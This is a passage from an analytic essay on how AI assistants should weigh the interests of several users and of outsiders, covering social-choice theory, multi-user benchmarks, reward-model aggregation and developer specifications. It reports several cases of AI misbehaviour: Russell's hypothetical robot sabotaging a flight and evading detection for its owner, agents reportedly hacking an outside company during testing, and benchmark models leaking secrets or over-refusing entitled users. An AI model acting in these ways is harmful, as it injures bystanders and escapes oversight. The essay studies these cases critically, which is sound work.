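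*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that this is no longer true when people's beliefs differ. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. To each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet before they see the cake.

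No robot with fixed weights can offer them the bet. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If it is higher, Alice gets all of it, and if it is lower, Bob does. At the exact borderlines, one of the two still expects at most 20. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal robot must instead choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1\,P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid o,a]+w_2\,P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid o,a],$$

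where $o$ is everything it has observed and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the starting weights. $P_1(o)$ is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to those observations, and $P_2(o)$ is the same for Bob. (These probabilities treat the robot's own past actions as interventions, not as evidence.) The robot also uses each person's own beliefs to judge how good an action is for that person. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving it all to Alice then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20.

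Critch notes that this looks like Bayesian updating algebraically but means something quite different. The robot is settling a bet, and Alice's weight rises because her forecast was better. In the weekend example, by contrast, Ana's weight rises because she wrote more. Critch's formula would change the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's only if their forecasts differed. If both had expected, with probability 0.8, that Ana would do most of the writing, and she did, the formula would multiply both weights by 0.8 and leave the ratio unchanged.

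Critch and Russell also show that a policy is Pareto-optimal for two principals exactly when, for some weights, it is optimal for a single decision problem in which a hidden coin toss has determined whose beliefs and utilities are the real ones. So an assistant could, in principle, serve two people by acting as if it had one principal of uncertain type, which seems to support the substitution claim. This works only if the coin's starting probabilities are the weights that Ana and Ben's interests should have, and if the assistant doesn't treat a message from Ana as evidence of how the coin landed. Somebody therefore has to decide how much each person counts before the assistant can stop representing them as separate principals.

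A Pareto-optimal policy can also be unfair. A robot that always gives the cake to Alice is Pareto-optimal, because Bob can't gain unless she loses. Critch and Russell leave the principals to bargain over the starting weights. They assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree, and they acknowledge that the loser of a bet may no longer want to honour the arrangement.

Some economists reject the argument for shifting weights. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, but they can't both be right, because the bet always produces a total of 30. Splitting the cake always produces 40. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. In its example, supporters and opponents of an amendment all vote for a two-thirds rule, because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters share its view. The agreement rests on inconsistent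 beliefs, which is a good reason not to treat it as decisive.

Two other papers show how much the result depends on the theorist's starting assumptions. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) derives equal weights for everybody, regardless of their beliefs. Such a rule would split the cake. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that if a society with beliefs of its own must respect two kinds of unanimous preference, in almost all cases only one person can have a positive weight. Critch and Russell's robot has no such collective belief, since it judges each person's utility by that person's beliefs. Even a perfect understanding of Alice and Bob would not determine which of these approaches a language model should follow.

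### The rules that models apply by default

A defender of the substitution claim can reply that nobody has to write down an aggregation rule. The training text contains many examples of families and committees reaching compromises, so a model may have learned how reasonable people settle conflicts and would suggest the lakeside town too. This is a better defence than denying that conflicts occur, because it accepts that the assistant needs a rule and holds that the model has already learned one. If so, we should look at what a model does when instructions conflict and it hasn't been told whose to follow.

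Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested how 14 open-weight models handle conflicting instructions, most of them with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. Each test included up to five instructions that a reply could not satisfy together, such as different ways to format the names in a data file. They kept the wording fixed and varied where each instruction appeared. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that range fell to 23% to 63%. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged.

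So the models had a default rule, but it depended largely on the order of the text. If an application pastes Ana's and Ben's wishes into one message, the same rule could favour whoever comes first. This is an extrapolation, because the instructions came from sources such as the operator, the user and a saved note, not from several people. People also care less about how a program formats names than about where they spend a weekend. The tests offered no compromise, and a model might do better when one exists.

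Wording can also matter. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave a small Llama model two conflicting instructions and estimated how much each contributed to the first word of the reply. An instruction attributed to a majority contributed at least as much as its rival in 71% of cases. An instruction in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's, did so in only 6.5%. The study tested one small model and measured influence indirectly, but if the result extends to group chats, Ana could gain influence just by writing that everyone else prefers the mountains.

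### When the assistant is told who has priority

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test 26 models on their benchmark, Muses-Bench, the broadest test so far of assistants with several users. They point out that ordinary training data has one role for the user and one for the assistant, and that training on human feedback usually reduces everyone's preferences to a single score. Because the interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different users, they put all the users' messages in the single user role and labelled each with its sender's name.

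In one of the three tasks, users with different levels of authority send requests at the same time. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer asks to continue. The assistant must decide which requests to accept and then carry them out. The task includes conditions that a program can check, such as a maximum length.

Almost every model carried out requests less accurately when the users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones. GLM-5.3 fell from 94.2% to 91.2%, Qwen3.5-397B from 92.4% to 82.0%, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86% to 62%. These drops don't necessarily mean that the models misjudged whose request had priority. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.9 out of 100 on a separate measure of which requests it accepted, so it probably made many of its errors in carrying those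 requests out.

In another task, the assistant guards confidential information that some users may see and others may not. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked it, with a privacy score of 99.9, but scored only 60.4 for helping the users who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for privacy and 84.1 for helping. Protecting one user can thus leave another without information they are entitled to, and the two scores alone don't show which balance is better. Protection also weakened in some longer conversations, with Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

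The remaining task is to schedule a meeting for people with different availability. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time. To find out why the task was difficult, Yang and colleagues reran it on four models, with a single organiser who spoke for everyone and answered from the participants' calendars. The participants and their constraints stayed the same. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points.

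The researchers conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. That is probably a large part of the difficulty, but an organiser reading from calendars may also give clearer answers than several simulated people negotiating. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker model to play the participants, success fell by 3 to 28 points, so the quality of the answers matters. The result also shows that a single-user assistant can work well for a group, provided somebody else first collects what everyone needs and presents it as one request.

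Other attempts to simplify the situation had mixed results, as the table shows. All figures are percentage-point changes from the ordinary multi-user version.

| Change to the task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting requests: each top-ranked user's request given alone | −7.1 | +0.3 | +5.8 | +11.0 |
| Conflicting requests: list of users' ranks and a procedure for conflicts added | −5.8 | +3.4 | −4.0 | +7.3 |
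| Conflicting requests: all lower-ranked users removed beforehand | not tested | not tested | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Confidential information: one user alone, help for entitled users | +2.6 | +39.2 | +8.4 | +9.2 |
| Confidential information: one user alone, privacy | +11.2 | −31.9 | −4.2 | −8.5 |
| Meeting: one organiser, availability given at the start | +23.4 | +31.5 | +26.9 | +21.4 |
| Meeting: one organiser, availability given when asked | +26.9 | +21.3 | +29.6 | +15.2 |

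Some of the smaller changes, including both of GPT-5.2's on conflicting requests, are within statistical uncertainty, but noise doesn't explain the whole pattern. Giving models each top-ranked request on its own helped two of them and made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing other users' requests can also remove context the assistant needs. When the requests were compatible, isolating one user's request did not improve any of the four models, so having several users was not in itself a problem in that task.

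All four models were more helpful to users entitled to confidential information when those users were alone with them, probably because someone else's attempts to extract secrets made the models more likely to refuse everyone. Yet three of the four also leaked more when they were alone with the person trying to extract the secrets. GPT-5.2 never leaked in group conversations but did so in 32% of these one-to-one conversations. Other users' legitimate requests seem to have made the models follow the rules more closely. Serving people one at a time, as the substitution claim proposes, would therefore have made some of these assistants less safe.

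These experiments leave the hardest part of Premise 5 untested, because the assistant never had to work out how much each person's interests should count. Yang and colleagues say they fixed the priorities in advance and did not have models infer them or learn them from users. In the requests task, the user with higher authority wins. In the confidential-information task, a list determines who may see what. In the meeting task, everyone has equal weight, and the required participants must be able to attend. The researchers describe the authority ranking as a feature of the test and do not recommend it for real workplaces. Developers can supply such rankings in practice, but Ana and Ben have no ranking, and neither do most families or groups of friends.

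A further test suggests that a model's inferences about users can affect whose requests it prioritizes, even when it has been instructed otherwise. Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and stated in the prompt that authority came from responsibility for the task, not from job title. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy dropped by 6.7 points, and the researchers think this is because it partly relied on seniority. A job title helps a model infer what a person knows and is likely to ask for, but Claude seems to have also used it to decide how much that person's request should count.

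## People outside the conversation, and where their interests are weighed

When Ana and Ben plan a trip in one chat, the assistant has messages from both. But many people affected by an assistant's work never write to it, or write to it only in a separate conversation.

Suppose a landlord asks for a letter persuading an elderly tenant to give up her flat for a small payment. The letter is legal. If it works, it benefits him by 10 units and harms her by 40, because she will have to leave the street where she has lived for thirty years. The assistant may understand the landlord perfectly. It may also infer a good deal about the tenant, because he mentions her age and a model trained on many accounts of people losing their homes can estimate how much the move would harm her. But if he gives her interests a weight of $c$ relative to his own, the letter is worth $10-40c$ to him, and an assistant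 that serves only him will write it whenever $c$ is below 0.25. Even if the assistant estimates $c$ accurately, it learns only how much the landlord cares about her, not how much weight it should give her interests itself.

In another case, Carla and Dev, who have never met, each ask an assistant to book a skin specialist's last appointment this month. The appointment is worth 6 to Carla, who wants reassurance about an old mole, and 9 to Dev, whose mole has started to bleed. Both requests are harmless and both assistants infer them correctly, but nothing in Carla's conversation refers to Dev. If the clinic accepts whoever books first and each is equally likely to be quicker, the appointment produces an average value of 7.5, compared with 9 if it went to Dev. The clinic's booking system is applying an aggregation rule, "first come, first served". If the clinic gives priority to urgent cases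 instead, Carla's assistant has a reason to describe her mole in alarming terms, just as people in a group chat have a reason to exaggerate.

If one company runs both assistants, it could let them share information, with some loss of privacy, but it would still need a rule for choosing between Carla and Dev.

### A machine loyal to its owner

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell considers a machine that serves one person and ignores everybody else. His robot, Robbie, is loyal to a woman called Harriet. When her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with a secretary-general, Robbie arranges a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane.

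Robbie won't do this if Harriet cares about other people, because her preferences then take the other passengers into account. If she is indifferent to them, Robbie has no reason not to do it, and might also steal money for her. The passengers' protection depends on Harriet's character, as the tenant's depends on $c$.

Russell expects the obvious remedy, restraining Robbie with rules, to fail. If Harriet were legally liable for whatever Robbie does, as dog owners are in many places, a capable machine would have a reason to avoid detection. Suppose a scheme is worth 10 to Harriet and carries a fine of 100. If the chance of getting caught is one half, its expected value is −40 and Robbie does not pursue it. If he can cut that chance to one in twenty, its expected value is 5 and he goes ahead.

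Russell thinks Robbie's loyalty to Harriet would cause trouble even if Robbie never committed a crime. Robbie would jump queues, and would walk past a man having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. Legislators would have to keep closing the loopholes that such machines found. Russell suggests that people leave many loopholes alone because they understand the moral principle behind a law or because they aren't ingenious enough to get around it.

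Russell's argument is strongest for very capable machines that act on their own, and weaker for a chatbot that drafts letters. But assistants increasingly act as well as write. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, during testing. The agents harmed an outsider while pursuing an assigned goal, though this is not quite Russell's case because they weren't serving an unscrupulous owner.

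Russell doesn't recommend giving everyone's interests equal weight either. A robot that did so might leave Harriet to cook her own dinner because people in Somalia needed its help more, and hardly anyone would buy one. A useful assistant has to favour its user to some extent, and somebody has to decide how much.

### What the training text contributes

A defender of the substitution claim can reply that real language models are less indifferent than Robbie. Many would object to a request to delay a plane, even if the prompt contained no instructions about aircraft. That is fair, but it means the passengers' interests entered the model somewhere other than the prompt.

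One source is pretraining. The training text includes complaints from tenants and travellers, and people who answer requests like the landlord's often mention the other person, so a model that predicts such answers well will sometimes do the same. However, the model learns from each view in proportion to how often it appears in the text, which may have little to do with how many people hold it.

Suppose 20% of a town's residents enjoy late parties and 80% would rather sleep, but each party-goer writes ten times as many messages about nightlife as each of the others. The party-goers then produce 2 / (2 + 0.8), or about 71%, of the text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will defend the music 71% of the time when asked whether it is all right to play it until two in the morning. More text from the same town won't correct this, and neither will better inference about the person asking.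 Young children write nothing, so they affect the model's predictions only if adults write about them.

*Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of the idea that a model could infer a fair rule by watching how a group behaves. It used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to share some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. GPT-4 played all the users, each following a policy such as "be selfish when making offers". An assistant, also run on GPT-4, started with a random policy and rewrote it after each of five rounds of games.

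When all the users had the same policy, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one revision. When 80% were selfish and 20% altruistic, it adopted a selfish policy in about 80% of the 20 runs and an altruistic one in the rest, rather than a compromise. Fränken and colleagues describe this as matching the distribution of policies in the group. In practice, it is like picking one member at random and adopting their policy, although nobody chose that rule for combining the group's policies.

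The learned policy also transferred poorly. When the players divided grams of medicine instead of dollars, an assistant that had learned to be selfish was strongly influenced by its starting policy, which the researchers had arbitrarily made altruistic. Although this was a small simulation with an old model, it shows that a system can infer a group's norms and combine them in a way its designers did not specify.

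### Pooled ratings and the Borda count

Post-training adds a second set of people, the annotators who compare replies. The scores in RLHF usually come from a *reward model*, a network trained on those comparisons. Its input is the request and the reply, without the annotator's identity, so it has to combine different annotators' preferences into one score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how a reward model combines different people's ratings. *Hidden context* is their term for anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the model's input. In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' ratings. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention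 it less. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

The table fills in this example with invented numbers for 100 raters and three possible replies.

| Reply about | Worth to each of 80 richer students | Worth to each of 20 poorer students | Average worth | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application essays | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 40% |
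| The Pell Grant | 3 | 30 | 8.4 | 20% |

All 100 raters prefer the essay reply to the one about campus visits, and 80 prefer it to the one about the grant, so it wins 180 of its 200 comparisons. Ranking the replies by comparisons won gives the same order as the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives two points to their favourite of three options, one to the next and none to the last. The essay reply gets 180 points, the campus reply 80 and the grant reply 40, so the grant reply comes last even though it has the highest average worth.

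Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks replies by their Borda count, given unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a sufficiently flexible reward model. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$, and $\hat u(a)$ the score that the model learns for $a$. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, training stops when the model predicts the right total number of wins for every reply:

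$$\sum_b \frac{e^{\hat u(a)}}{e^{\hat u(a)}+e^{\hat u(b)}}=\sum_b p(a,b).$$

The left side of the equation increases with $\hat u(a)$, so a reply that wins more comparisons gets a higher score. The equation doesn't include the 30 points the grant is worth to a poorer student, because a comparison records only which reply somebody preferred.

If the grant were worth 6 to those students instead of 30, every comparison would come out the same way, but the average worth of the grant reply would be 3.6 and the essay reply would be best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average worth from such comparisons alone. They also describe a case in which the learned order does match the order of average worth, because the hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every reply. Assuming such noise may be reasonable for careless ratings, but not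 for a grant that matters only to some people.

Ignoring the strength of preferences can also protect people. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 60 raters rank the essay reply first, the grant second and campus visits last, while the other 40 rank the grant first, campus visits second and essays last. The essay reply beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but the grant wins with 140 points to the essay reply's 120. If the developers had left out the reply about campus visits, the essay reply would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a known weakness of the rule. It also cites Dai and Fleisig, who caution that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of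 related replies and changes as the data comes in. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the reward model than to the finished assistant.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply, which shows where raters might disagree. They tested this on data in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without labels to distinguish them. One version of the method detected that the data combined different standards. The replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixture.

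The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher than a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The other version of the new method initially did so for 32.1%. When the researchers judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, this fell to 13.4%, though accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points below the ordinary model's. Detecting the disagreement made the model safer only once they added a rule for dealing with it. Their rule resembles the one in the kitchen example that gives priority to whoever comes off worse.

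None of this brings the elderly tenant into the decision. The company chooses the raters, and her interests affect their ratings only if they think of her.

### What developers write down

Developers also state whose interests an assistant should consider. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave and plays a part in their training. Anthropic uses "principal" for anyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users. Anthropic distinguishes them from people whose interests Claude should take into account without acting for them. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent that party's interests.

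When a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of outsiders, Anthropic wants Claude to behave like a contractor who builds what clients want without violating the safety codes that protect others. Claude should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented, among other things. Anthropic doesn't give a formula for combining these considerations. Claude would have to judge whether the harm to the tenant outweighs the letter's value to the landlord.

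Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to treat its reply as a policy for all of them. Most people who ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas are probably curious or concerned about safety, so Claude can answer. Other tasks are so risky that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million would use the answer to harm others.

Suppose 999 of the 1,000 users would each gain 1 from an answer, and the remaining one would use it to do harm $h$ to a stranger. Answering everyone is worthwhile if $h$ is less than 999. With better inference about each user, Claude could improve on this policy by refusing only the dangerous one. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks how to whittle a knife so that he can kill his sister, and Claude should withhold the instructions it would give to others. But inference about the users doesn't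 determine how to weigh a stranger's injury against the convenience of 999 people.

When principals conflict, Anthropic generally gives operators priority over users. Exceptions include cases where doing so would seriously harm outsiders or work against users' basic interests. This priority is based on role, so it doesn't help in choosing between Carla and Dev, who are both users.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Its five central values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances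 of the people affected. A *chain of command* settles conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

OpenAI is wary of letting a model decide what is good for society. *Our approach to the model spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, and that its models should follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal on their own initiative. OpenAI therefore does much of the weighing of outside people's interests in advance, when it writes the rules.

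Under the October revision, the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions moved from the root level, which is reserved for the Spec itself, to the user level. Users can explicitly override principles at that level, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He regrets the change, though he reports that Claude Opus thought it made no practical difference given what users could already do. The Spec's absolute prohibitions are unchanged, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes that the revision also clarifies the guidance on authorisation and trade-offs between goals. The move still matters in principle, because harm to outsiders is often a side effect of what a user wants.

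Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. The last appointment would be a difficult case, since both users make a reasonable request. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

The two documents weaken the evidence that inferring the user can replace modelling many principals. If a deployed assistant considers outsiders, that doesn't show that inferring the user was enough, because its developer also wrote rules about several parties and trained the model to follow them.

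### One client within a legal system

A defender can accept all this and still argue that the assistant needs to understand only its user. A lawyer serves one client and does not try to work out what would be best for everyone. The opposing party has a lawyer too, a judge decides between them, and a legislature has already weighed the interests of people who will never enter the courtroom. Personal assistants could work the same way, each serving its user within the law and a set of general rules.

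This is the best case for the substitution claim. Carla's assistant wouldn't need access to Dev's medical history, and users could trust their assistants to be on their side. The clinic would remain responsible for allocating its appointments, and patients could complain to it if its rule was unfair. An assistant that tried to calculate the best outcome for everyone would need far more information and could do far more damage if it was wrong. Anthropic's rule about negotiations already resembles this arrangement.

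Lawyers must follow professional rules as well as their clients' instructions and the criminal law. The American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to reveal a client's confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, and they forbid a lawyer to represent both sides of a lawsuit. The profession wrote such rules partly to protect people other than the client. A company whose model negotiates for both a landlord and a tenant would face a similar conflict of interest, but on a larger scale than any law firm has.

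The arrangement also depends on the other party having comparable help. If the landlord has an excellent assistant and the tenant has none, the tenant may sign away a right she didn't know she had, without anyone breaking the law. Russell's objection adds to this problem, because laws written for people assume human limits on patience and ingenuity. A clinic's first-come rule works tolerably well when patients telephone, but much less well when some have assistants that check for cancellations every second.

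Russell's objection is not decisive, since the general rules could require more than the law does. A company might tell its assistants not to exploit an opponent's ignorance. But the more such rules it adds, the more it has to decide how much other people's interests count. The analogy therefore supports a narrower claim, that an individual assistant can often leave this weighing to others. Legislatures, clinics and developers would still need to consider many people at once.

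### Inferring individuals, then combining them openly

Inferring what a person thinks can also help with weighing people's interests. A language model can estimate each person's preferences separately, and an explicit rule can then combine them.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed one such method in *Generative Social Choice* to represent a group's free-text opinions with a short list of statements. A language model estimates how much a particular person would agree with a statement, and it writes new statements that a set of people would support.

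With 100 people and five statements, the procedure first looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. It assigns the statement to those 20, sets them aside and repeats this with the other 80. If the model does both tasks perfectly, the final list has a property called *balanced justified representation*. This means that no group of 20 could find another statement that all of them would rate at or above some level, while each rates their assigned statement below it.

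In the noisy town, 20 party-goers among 100 residents could claim one of the five statements, however much they wrote. In a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the five statements. The original guarantee requires flawless estimates, which no language model provides, but Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia extended it in 2025 to cover approximate ones. A more basic limitation is that representing five views doesn't settle a conflict between them, and Carla and Dev need a single decision about one appointment.

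*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that tries to produce a single statement that a small group can endorse. Each member writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

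If one option beats every other option head to head, the Schulze method selects it. In the example with 60 and 40 raters, it would therefore choose the essay reply, whereas the Borda count chose the grant. Neither result is simply correct, but Tessler and colleagues chose their rule deliberately and published it, so others can argue with the choice.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of comparisons, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members tended to agree more after the process. An analysis of the wording suggested that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a demographically representative British sample.

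These results show that people like the statements, not that the statements are fair. The system doesn't check facts, and the participants respond to drafts without talking to one another. It may also be easier to agree on a sentence about childcare policy than to give up a medical appointment. In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) object more broadly that taking part in democratic decisions has value in itself, which predicting people's views cannot replace. They argue that language models should not be used in formal decision-making, but they are more hopeful about using them to support informal public debate.

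Both methods also consider only the people who take part. An elderly tenant whom nobody invites has no more influence on the Habermas Machine than on her landlord's AI assistant. She would find it easier to object to the Habermas Machine, though, because the organisers can publish who took part and how they combined the answers. She has no practical way to find out how much weight a language model's training gave to people like her.
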